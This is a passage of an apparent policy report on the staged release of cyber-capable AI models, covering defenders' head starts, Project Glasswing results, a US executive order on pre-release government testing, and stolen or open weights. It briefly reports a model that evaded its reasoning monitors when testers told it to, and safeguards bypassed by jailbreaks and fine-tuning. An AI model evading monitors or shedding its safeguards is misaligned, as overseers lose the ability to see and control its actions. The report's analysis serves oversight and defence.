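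The plan was weakest on the conditions for moving to the next stage. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says that Blue users will get access after the testers, but doesn't specify what results the testing must produce first. OpenAI released its specialized model GPT-6 Cyber in much the same way. Selected customers of Daybreak Red, the higher tier, received it on 5 November, and all approved Red customers were to get it "over the coming weeks", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. On the same day, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to every Red customer.

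A release timetable is hard to defend against impatient customers if it sets no conditions for moving to the next stage. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Astra's staggered rollout frustrated users and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized and promised broader access soon. After such a promise, a company would find it awkward to announce that a stage had gone badly.

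Even a stage with good conditions depends on the developer being able to see what the model is doing. OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading the reasoning it writes before acting. The *Safety overview* reports that Astra controls this text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. A month without alarms is therefore weaker evidence of safe behavior than it would have been for Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to break security rules, so these results don't suggest that it is hiding misconduct.

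### When a head start is long enough

Giving defenders a model first is useful only if they can find a flaw, build the patch and get users to install it before attackers get access to the model.

Suppose a vendor needs 10 days to find a flaw and 45 to build and install the patch, for a total of 55 days. A 60-day head start on attackers leaves five days to spare. If the head start is 40 days, attackers have 15 days in which they can use an equally good model to find the same flaw while some machines are still unpatched.

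The defenders' head start ends when attackers get equal capability from any source. That source could be the developer's public release, a rival's model, a stolen account, a jailbreak or an open-weight model. The developer can therefore set a maximum length for the head start but can't guarantee that it will last any particular time.

In the example, a model that finds the flaw in one day instead of ten saves nine days, while halving the time to patch saves more than 22. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that AI is moving the bottleneck from finding flaws to fixing them, and they consider the problem worst for open-source software. Somebody has to reproduce each reported flaw, discard the duplicates and false alarms, and write, review and ship a fix. The capacity to do this doesn't grow automatically when a model produces more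 reports. Mozilla credited Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with finding 271 bugs fixed in a single version of its Firefox browser, 180 of them of high severity.

Large batches also create a queue. If the vendor in the example finds 200 flaws by day 10 and can start work on four a day, it closes the last of them around day 104. A 60-day head start is comfortable for one flaw but too short for most of this batch.

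Patches also create a risk, because attackers can compare the repaired program with the old one to find the flaw. Landolt and colleagues cite evidence that this once took days or weeks and now takes hours. Users who are slow to install a patch are therefore in danger even if the attackers never get the new model.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell how far repairs have progressed. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and said that 588 of them were previously unknown. It also found 81 serious flaws in Firefox. According to CNA, OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical Linux findings with proposed patches, and Mozilla had begun to release fixes. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing the trade publication CyberScoop, says that the owners had already patched everything. Anyone deciding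 whether to widen access would need to know which account is right.

### What Project Glasswing achieved

Project Glasswing is the largest test so far of giving defenders a head start. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. The twelve launch partners included Anthropic itself, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. They received Mythos Preview to search their own and open-source software for flaws, and many had already used it for several weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries.

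Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, measured the effect using public records of software flaws. A flaw disclosed by a vendor or researcher normally receives an identifier in a common international system, along with a date, the products affected and often the finder's name. Mosk counted monthly disclosures for the 13 Glasswing firms and for 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after it. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of the Chinese firms could join. Mosk compared how much each group changed, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between them.

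Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. Before the launch, a typical member disclosed 29 flaws per month, so the estimate amounts to about 36 more per month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose fastest, to about two and a half times their earlier level. When Mosk repeated the analysis as if the programme had started a year earlier, the effect disappeared, as expected.

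The size of the effect depends on the comparison. The rise was about 40% relative to 26 large firms outside China, though this estimate was less certain. That comparison covers only the first two months, ending in May, because some of those firms may have gained access in June. The smaller rise still suggests that part of the 120% may come from differences between American and Chinese companies that have little to do with Mythos.

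The records of who found each flaw give another reason to doubt that Mythos caused the whole rise in reported flaws. The average Glasswing firm went from finding about 4 flaws a month internally to finding 32, which is good evidence that Mythos helped. But the increase in internal finds accounts for only about a third of the total rise, or two fifths on a more generous count. Reports from outsiders also tripled, mostly from people with no credited finds in 2024. Independent researchers had no access to Mythos, so something else, perhaps the public AI models, must explain much of their contribution.

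#### Did attackers lose anything?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. The fall may not reflect better security, because the number of exploited flaws did not change in the comparison with other large firms. The share would halve from 1.4% to 0.7%, for example, if a vendor disclosed 2,000 flaws instead of 1,000 and attackers still exploited 14. Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established".

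The figures rule out a doubling of attacks, which was feared because publishing twice as many flaws would give attackers twice as many openings. They are too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase. Attacks might also fall later, since attackers had probably prepared most of the exploits they used between April and September before the programme began.

The vendors kept up with repairs, at least for the flaws that became public. They fixed flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, an outside programme, about as fast as before, and Mosk can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month, most of them still undisclosed, while Mosk's estimate for the 13 firms implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. The difference may reflect a long queue of known but unrepaired flaws.

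Outside researchers, whom vendors pay for each valid report, shifted their work to other vendors. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month. If this holds up, the model indirectly gave some protection to vendors without access to it. However, each researcher reported very few flaws, and part of the decline may be the continuation of a drift that began in 2025.

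These findings come from a single-author preprint. Anthropic chose very large American firms with strong security teams as partners, rather than selecting firms at random, and these firms might have increased their searches anyway. Chinese firms also disclose flaws under stricter national rules. Mosk counts vendors' disclosures and patches but cannot see whether users installed the patches. The study is good evidence that early access helped these companies find flaws, but much weaker evidence that it made users' computers safer.

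#### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public 63 days after it announced Glasswing. The model's safeguards kept most attackers from using it in place of Mythos Preview. But if a jailbreak had fully bypassed those safeguards, a flaw that takes 55 days to fix would have been closed before the release only if work on it had begun within eight days of the Glasswing announcement.

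OpenAI's public GPT-5.5 had also narrowed the gap before then. On one academic test of 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. The difference was wider on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. GPT-5.5 had safeguards too, but these results suggest that the partners' lead was partial from the start.

### A game between a lab, a defender and an attacker

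Glasswing can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone at once. *The Oracle's Gambit*, published in July 2026, uses a mathematical game to study that question.

The game has three players: an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first and commits to a window, the number of weeks for which only the defender has the new model. A window of zero means immediate public release, and the lab can also withhold the model from both sides. The defender and the attacker then compete over one to three software flaws for up to 48 weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, then build, test and ship a patch, which users install gradually over about nine weeks. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and reverse-engineer it. Each attempt at a step succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's AI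 model. The lab wants to limit the damage but is penalized for every week of delay.

Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards, working out the best play in the last round, then in the one before it, and so on to the start. They repeat this for every possible window and pick the window that is best for the lab.

These probabilities give the average time each side takes. If a step succeeds with probability *p* each week, it takes 1/*p* weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, the attacker has a 0.31 probability of finding a flaw each week and a 0.26 probability of writing an exploit, so the two steps take 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. Leaving out the route through the patch and counting one week for shipping, the same calculation gives these averages for the other cases.

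| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6, the older model | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides move to the new model, the attacker saves 4.6 weeks and the defender saves 3, so the attacker's lead roughly doubles. Some of this comes from the probabilities used, in which Mythos improves most at writing exploits. The rest arises because a defender must test a patch before shipping it and then wait for users to install it, and no model makes users faster. An attacker who is ready sooner has more weeks to do damage before the patch has spread. If only the defender has the new model, the patch comes out before the attacker is ready.

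The full game shows the same pattern. As both sides advance together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's overall result hardly changes. When the defender has Mythos and the attacker is one generation behind, the frequency falls to 0.26. The best window for the release of Mythos is 24 weeks with two flaws in play, but only 12 with one.

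Landolt and colleagues then varied the probabilities at random, 150 times for each of four successive model releases. Early release to the defender was the lab's best choice in 80% to 95% of these draws. The share was lowest for the small step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and highest for the step to Mythos Preview.

The probabilities behind that range are estimates from a language model, GPT-5.1, not measurements. Landolt and colleagues had it play five security experts and estimate each rate from benchmark results and developers' own documents. The random draws reflect how far the five simulated experts disagreed, so the range is not the chance that early release is the right policy. If GPT-5.1 is wrong about how quickly companies test patches, all five probably share the error. The cost of delay is also an assumption, although early release of Mythos remained the best choice across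 the costs they tried.

The larger difficulty is that the lab in this game is the attacker's only source of better AI. For the whole 168 days, no competitor releases an equal model and nobody steals one. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to future work. In reality, 168 days is about as long as the four-to-seven-month lag that the UK AI Security Institute found for two leading Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks. The game is good evidence for giving defenders access first, but much weaker evidence for how long the window should be.

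### Who gets to be a defender

The game has only one defender, so it doesn't cover how to choose which of the millions of real defenders get access first. Anthropic chose its launch partners by itself, and all of them have their headquarters in the United States. JPMorganChase could search its systems with Mythos in April while other banks waited, and no public body made that decision.

The best defence of that choice is that a patch protects everyone who uses the product. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, customers benefit even in countries whose companies Anthropic excludes. This is a strong argument for starting with the makers of operating systems and browsers, but a weaker one for including a bank, because the bank's early access mostly protects the bank itself.

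Someone other than the developer could make the choice. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose sorting AI systems into three tiers, with stricter access conditions for more capable systems, and compare who might assign the tiers. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody checks their work. Regulators have authority but are slow and tend to use crude thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer an independent evaluation body that publishes its criteria. Such a body would still depend on developers for early information about a new model, and it would have to decide within weeks to be useful in a staged release.

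The inequality between countries is harder to address. Mosk compares Glasswing to an export control because it distributes a strategic technology along geopolitical lines, even though a private company drew them. Developers have widened access somewhat. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists access for NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. OpenAI says ENISA used its models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and Poland's response team helped find six in a router operating system, all since fixed. This work is useful, but everyone on the list is an ally or partner of the United States, and the wider access doesn't extend to hospitals in countries that no developer considers friendly.

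Developers could share a model's findings without releasing the model. OpenAI did this when it ran GPT-6 Cyber on Linux and Firefox and sent the results to the maintainers. Developers could do the same for software from excluded countries, but this could alert a government to unrepaired flaws. Chinese law requires vendors to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days, so the Chinese state would also learn of any flaw reported to a Chinese router maker.

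According to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, some security researchers in the favoured countries also complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their complaint is fair if those models are good enough for the attack in question, because restricting Daybreak Blue then doesn't delay the attackers and only holds back defenders who are still waiting for access. But admitting everyone at the start would increase the risk of theft, since somebody could steal access from any organization that has it.

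### Rules that staging makes practical

A law can set conditions for widening access to a model. It could require the developer of a hosted model to file a plan that states who gets access first, what will be measured, which results permit the next stage and which events would reverse it. An inspector could then compare the plan with the provider's account records. This requirement would have exposed the gap in OpenAI's announcements, which gave the order in which access would widen but no test for moving to the next stage. For a model that people download, the law has to set its conditions before the model is first published.

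A law can also require developers to give defenders early access. It would work best if it named the organizations, such as the maintainers of widely used operating systems, browsers and network equipment, and gave smaller maintainers money as well as access. Anthropic's $4 million in donations was small compared with its $100 million in credits, even though help seems most needed with patching.

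Such a duty needs a deadline. If wider release had to wait for vendors to patch their software, one slow vendor could hold up everyone else. Some Glasswing partners, such as Google, also sell competing models and might not mind a delay. Security researchers already limit how long they wait for vendors, usually giving them 90 days to fix a flaw, sometimes with 30 more, before publishing the details. A release rule could set a similar limit. It could also count patches for severe flaws rather than disclosures, since a vendor could inflate the number of disclosures with trivial ones.

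The rule should also cover the case where the head start ends early. A legislature can bind developers in its own country, but it can't stop a foreign rival from releasing an equally capable model in the third week. If that happens, the developer should have to offer the defensive functions to the remaining vetted defenders immediately, regardless of the timetable. Someone would have to judge whether the rival model is equally capable, and the two tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 show how much the answer can depend on the test.

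A law can avoid setting periods that are plainly too short, even though it can't guarantee that defenders will finish in time. In the 30-day window for government testing before release, for example, the vendor with the 55-day repair would find its flaw but get less than halfway through the patching.

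## Government testing before release

A developer that releases a model in stages normally decides when the first stage begins and who takes part. The US government asked for a say in both decisions in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order invites developers to submit their most capable models for government testing before sharing them with outside partners.

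### What the order says

Section 3 of the order, which contains the main provisions, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a benchmark and a framework (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

The benchmark is a classified process for testing a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies also set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that this puts an intelligence agency in charge instead of a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so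 a model that was poor at hacking but could help somebody design a pathogen would not be covered.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development would count as covered. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order also directs CISA to make it easier for operators of critical infrastructure to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, and names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. If officials carry this out, early access could reach defenders that a developer choosing alone would probably overlook.

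The order doesn't define what counts as passing or failing the tests, or specify what a developer should do if the testers find something alarming or haven't finished by day 30.

The final clause of Section 3 of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The clause does not limit officials' other powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them, export control, against Anthropic. The order also creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer that thinks the NSA has wrongly designated its model would need another law to challenge the decision.

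### What a review needs

Testing can change a release only while the developer still controls the model. A late result is still useful for a hosted model, but testers of an open-weight model have to finish before its weights are uploaded. Testing before release also does not address harm a model causes inside the developer's own systems, because the order counts its 30 days back from the release to partners and sets no rules for internal use.

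The government also needs a test that separates dangerous ability from ordinary ability. Any threshold will misclassify some models by luck. If a benchmark has 100 independent tasks and the threshold is 60, a model that solves 55% of such tasks on average has about an 18% chance of reaching it. With 1,000 tasks and a threshold of 600, the chance falls below 0.1%. Adding tasks reduces these errors, but it doesn't establish whether the tasks resemble a real attack, and a model can also have abilities that a test of its outputs fails to reveal.

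In Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Stamos, a security expert who opposed the June order against Anthropic, called the available security evaluations "not fantastic". Anthropic's Mythos did much better than other models on some of them and only a little better on others. A threshold might therefore cover only Mythos, several ordinary models, or none, depending on the test used.

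Governments have a good reason to keep test questions secret, because they can trust the results only if no model has seen the questions. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which it had developed with the government's testing centre CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the test instead of the skill.

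This argument doesn't apply to the threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have for decades published the figures that trigger a control, such as the bit length of encryption, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) draws a similar contrast with the EU AI Act, whose classification criteria are public. Encryption is an imperfect comparison because a company can count the bits in its own product but can't work out its score on a test it has never seen. De Mooy therefore suggests a public screen, based on computing power or listed capabilities, that tells developers whether to expect a review. Computing power is easier to measure than capabilities but, like a model's size, is only a rough guide to hacking ability.

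The order makes government access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and use, but it doesn't specify where the tests take place. If the NSA sends classified questions to a model on the developer's servers, the company's logs will record them. If the developer sends the weights to a government site, they could be stolen from there too. The rules on use also matter because the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones, and a model that finds software flaws would help with both. The order doesn't settle whether the agency may do more with a submitted model than test it, and leaves that decision to the framework.

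Finally, the testers have to finish in time. If the government has two teams and each needs 20 days per model, they could test about 36 models a year. But if four developers submit models in the same week, the teams won't finish the last two until day 40, ten days after the window closes. The order directs the government to expand one hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists, if money is available, but demand for testing may grow faster than the programme. In August, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency wanted much broader access and that its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

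The government was also divided about who should test models. CAISI already did so under agreements with developers. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. The pause deprived outsiders of an existing source of results while the government was building a classified one.

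### Review days come out of the defenders' time

Under the order's text, the government's 30-day window comes before the partners get access, so it delays the software companies and hospitals that would use the model to find and repair their own flaws. Press reports often describe the window as 30 days before release, which wrongly suggests that it delays only the public.

Government review does little harm if no rival is close to releasing an equally capable model, because the developer can delay the public release by 30 days and give the partners the same head start as before. If a rival is about to release one, the developer can't delay, and each day of review shortens the partners' head start by a day.

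The table uses the vendor from the last section, which needs 55 days to find a flaw and get the patch installed, and assumes that a rival publicly releases an equal model 70 days after this one is ready for testing. It compares the length in the signed order with two others discussed before the signing. A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR.

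| Length of review | When the vendor finishes its repair | Compared with the rival's release on day 70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 55 | 15 days early |
| 14 days | Day 69 | 1 day early |
| 30 days | Day 85 | 15 days late |
| 90 days | Day 125, using the rival's model from day 70 | 55 days late |

The figures are invented, but the order's drafters faced this choice, and it makes the cut from 90 days to 30 look sensible. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Trump had withdrawn the earlier draft because he feared it "could have been a blocker" to the American lead over China. The time defenders lose is a separate argument for the cut.

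Testing first lets officials find out, while few people have access, whether the model's safeguards are weak or a proposed partner has been careless with its accounts. It also lets them start protecting government systems. Thirty days is a maximum, so the government could keep these benefits with less delay by starting its tests while the model is still in development, which the order permits, or by letting a few makers of widely used software begin work in the first week.

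### GPT-5.6 and the question of who decides

The first major test of the new relationship came before the framework existed, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview to about 20 approved customers on 26 June 2026, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and was starting with a small group "at their request". OpenAI had also told the government which partners were taking part.

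OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly called the limited preview "bad news", said that OpenAI had planned an open launch, and promised to reach general availability as fast as possible. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

Journalists described what happened in between as a decision by officials. On 29 June, Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the model was "waiting for government approval", and took this as a sign that the treatment of Anthropic had become policy for the whole industry. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system in which the government sets the standards and decides who gets early access and when the public may have the model.

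The White House denies that it approves releases. The order supports this legally, because it states that it does not authorize a licence, and there is no penalty for ignoring a request made under it. OpenAI also described what it received as a request.

Both accounts can be accurate. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had good reason to think that refusing would harm it. A senior official told Politico that the export controls on Anthropic were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A company could reasonably conclude that if it refuses a request, officials may issue an order. Outsiders don't know what the government would have done if OpenAI had launched on schedule, so calling the arrangement "licensing" goes a little further than the evidence. The evidence does show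 that OpenAI changed its release plan at the government's request and went ahead after officials agreed.

The episode also shows the drawback of deciding by request. No published rule set out what OpenAI's model had to demonstrate or why some customers had to wait. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical in which officials approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leave out the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests this has happened, but the public would have no reliable way to find out if it did.

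### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that White House staff went through the final version with a larger group of companies, including Microsoft, on 4 August.

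The administration did not plan to publish the framework. Many observers had expected to read it, because the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that the lack of a classification did not mean the administration would "broadcast" the details to everyone. That distinction is fair, but the framework is supposed to contain the confidentiality rules, the restrictions on how the government uses a model and the arrangements for trusted partners, and it is hard to see how publishing those would help an attacker.

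Critics with very different politics objected to the scheme's secrecy. A writer at the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that the public would not learn the criteria, the partners' names or which companies had been invited to take part. The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued federal agencies to get them, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government responded in September with 132 pages. The group gave them to Marcus (2026), who wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

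In October the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article by the writer of the Center for American Progress piece, said it remained unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to allied governments that run their own tests before release. If the American window comes first and developers can't share models during it, allied testers would start no earlier than the trusted partners.

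#### The complaint from open-source developers

A coalition of groups from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. However, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the August meetings covered open-source models and included staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive champions them.

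The complaint is still strong, because developers of open-weight models can't take back a release and so have the most to lose from misjudging the threshold. A small company that hasn't seen the framework must either ask the NSA about a model that may be nowhere near the threshold, or publish it and risk learning too late that officials consider it dangerous. Large companies that attended the meetings can plan their training and release dates around the review.

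#### November and December 2026

The framework appears to have remained unpublished in early December, but the companies and agencies continued to cooperate in other ways. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that American developers had disclosed AI discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no immediate and widespread threat. This is a good example of voluntary cooperation, but outside cryptographers can't check the conclusion because the statement doesn't name the affected systems.

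The administration also set dates under a separate voluntary accord that six large companies signed in September. Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed to set up in-house teams and engage outside auditors by 31 December to check their models' safety, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The accord relies on auditors the companies hire, so it doesn't replace government tests.

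Congress may press harder for the framework once Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but Executive Order 14438, signed on 20 November, could make it difficult to get information from AI companies with federal contracts. The order requires all federal contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026). OpenAI has a contract with the Defense Department, so a committee that asked the company how the government reviewed GPT-5.6 might have to fight the White House for the answer.

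### A voluntary scheme or a licence

A licence would need the same tests, secure facilities and staff as the voluntary scheme, and several things besides.

| Situation | Voluntary scheme | Licence required by statute |
|---|---|---|
| A developer is unsure whether its model is covered | It can ask the NSA | It needs a published line that it can check by itself |
| A developer doesn't submit its model | It may release the model anyway | It breaks the law by releasing the model |
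| The tests run late | The developer may go ahead | The statute must say whether silence means yes or no |
| The tests find a serious danger | Officials can ask for changes or a delay | Officials can refuse, and the developer can appeal |
| The developer alters the model after the tests | It can submit the model again | Someone must check that the released model is the licensed one |
| A foreign developer publishes its weights | The scheme can't stop it | The licence can't stop it either |

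A voluntary testing scheme and a general licence differ more in their legal requirements than in their technical ones. The president could set up a voluntary scheme alone, and a later president could abolish it as easily. A general licence would almost certainly need an act of Congress, because courts are reluctant to find such a large power in an old statute that doesn't clearly grant it. It might also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should carry First Amendment protections regardless. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and submit to prompt review by a court. An AI licensing scheme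 with these safeguards would take longer to design than the present scheme but would be much harder to abuse.

Supporters of the voluntary scheme can point out that the agencies built it in two months and can change the benchmark as models improve without waiting for Congress. Companies may also share more with officials who can't punish them for what they disclose, as the cryptography discoveries suggest. But this openness depends on developers being free to refuse. Once they believe that refusing leads to an export order, they have the same reason to hide bad news as a licence applicant, without the rights an applicant has.

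One argument for a licence is that the developer that doesn't want to be tested may be the one that most needs it. A statute would also treat competitors alike and bind future administrations. De Mooy accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle, but asks for published thresholds, a fixed timetable, clear outcomes and accountability. The present order sets only a time limit. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override.

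Both arrangements also face reasonable objections. If the tests can't reliably separate dangerous models from ordinary ones, officials will delay useful models and approve harmful ones, with or without a statute. Neither arrangement controls a foreign rival, and both can leave defenders less time. A licence would probably also favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and a month's delay more easily than a start-up can. People who find these objections decisive would rather let developers release models and hold them liable for the harm. Liability is a weak remedy for a cyberattack whose damage exceeds what the developer could pay, and it gives defenders no warning.

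Congress could take a middle course between the two by requiring developers above a public threshold to submit their models for testing, but letting them release when the testing period ends unless the government persuades a court to stop them. Officials couldn't block a model simply by failing to respond. They would have to show a judge the results of the government's classified benchmark, in a closed hearing if necessary. If the developer planned to publish the model's weights, the court would have to rule before it did so.

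## When the weights leave the developer: publication, theft and copying

Publication is only one way for a developer to lose control of a model. A thief can copy the weights from the developer's servers, and a rival can reproduce some of the model's abilities without the weights by training its own model on the original's answers.

### What a copy lets its holder do

If an intruder runs a capable model on his own processors to break into a hospital's network, the developer has no account to suspend and no log to give investigators. If the developer publishes a corrected version, the intruder can keep using the old one. He can also fine-tune the model to stop it from refusing requests, though recent open-weight models have few refusals to remove.

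The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily bypassed these refusals. AISI and the US testing body CAISI then jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations.

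Honest users can weaken safeguards too. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning damaged a model's safety training, and standard tests often missed the damage. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records could weaken the model's safeguards without noticing.

Some of the instruments that governments use stop working at this point, while others survive at least in part.

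| Instrument | What it can still do once others hold the weights |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal order | Stop the developer and cooperating download sites from offering the model, but not disable private copies |
| Limits on users | Make hosting companies check their own customers, but not people who run the model themselves |
| Export controls | Limit access to the chips that run the model, but not retrieve the file |
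| Testing | Prevent a bad release if it comes before publication; afterwards, only warn defenders |
| Duties on hosting services | Require monitoring and account closure for customers who rent a model |
| Rules on use | Punish a user whom the authorities can identify and reach |
| Liability | Make a known developer or user pay, if a victim can prove where the harm came from |
| Preparing defences | Protect people whatever model the attacker uses |

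Developers need to test what other people could turn a model into before they publish its weights. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, for example, its staff trained a copy to be better at dangerous biology and hacking, and reported that it still fell short of the company's closed model o3.

A licence alone is a weak way to restrict how people use a model. Meta's licence prohibited military uses of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. A criminal law carries stronger penalties than a licence, but enforcing it still requires catching the user.

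### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, so a little more training can make it accessible again. Earlier safeguards designed to resist tampering failed within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer (each step adjusts the weights once). In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried removing text on a dangerous subject before training so that the model would never learn it, using biological threats as their test case.

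They needed to find such text among hundreds of millions of documents without using much computation. They used a language model to compile a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any training document that contained at least two of the keywords went to a small classifier, which separated risky biology from ordinary biology. Fewer than 9% of documents needed this second check, and the classifier used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

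The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model received all the data and the others received filtered versions. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keywords flagged, about 8% of the main training set.

To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used multiple-choice questions about biology. The knowledge tested is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. A model can beat random guessing without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% rather than 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and built a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side.

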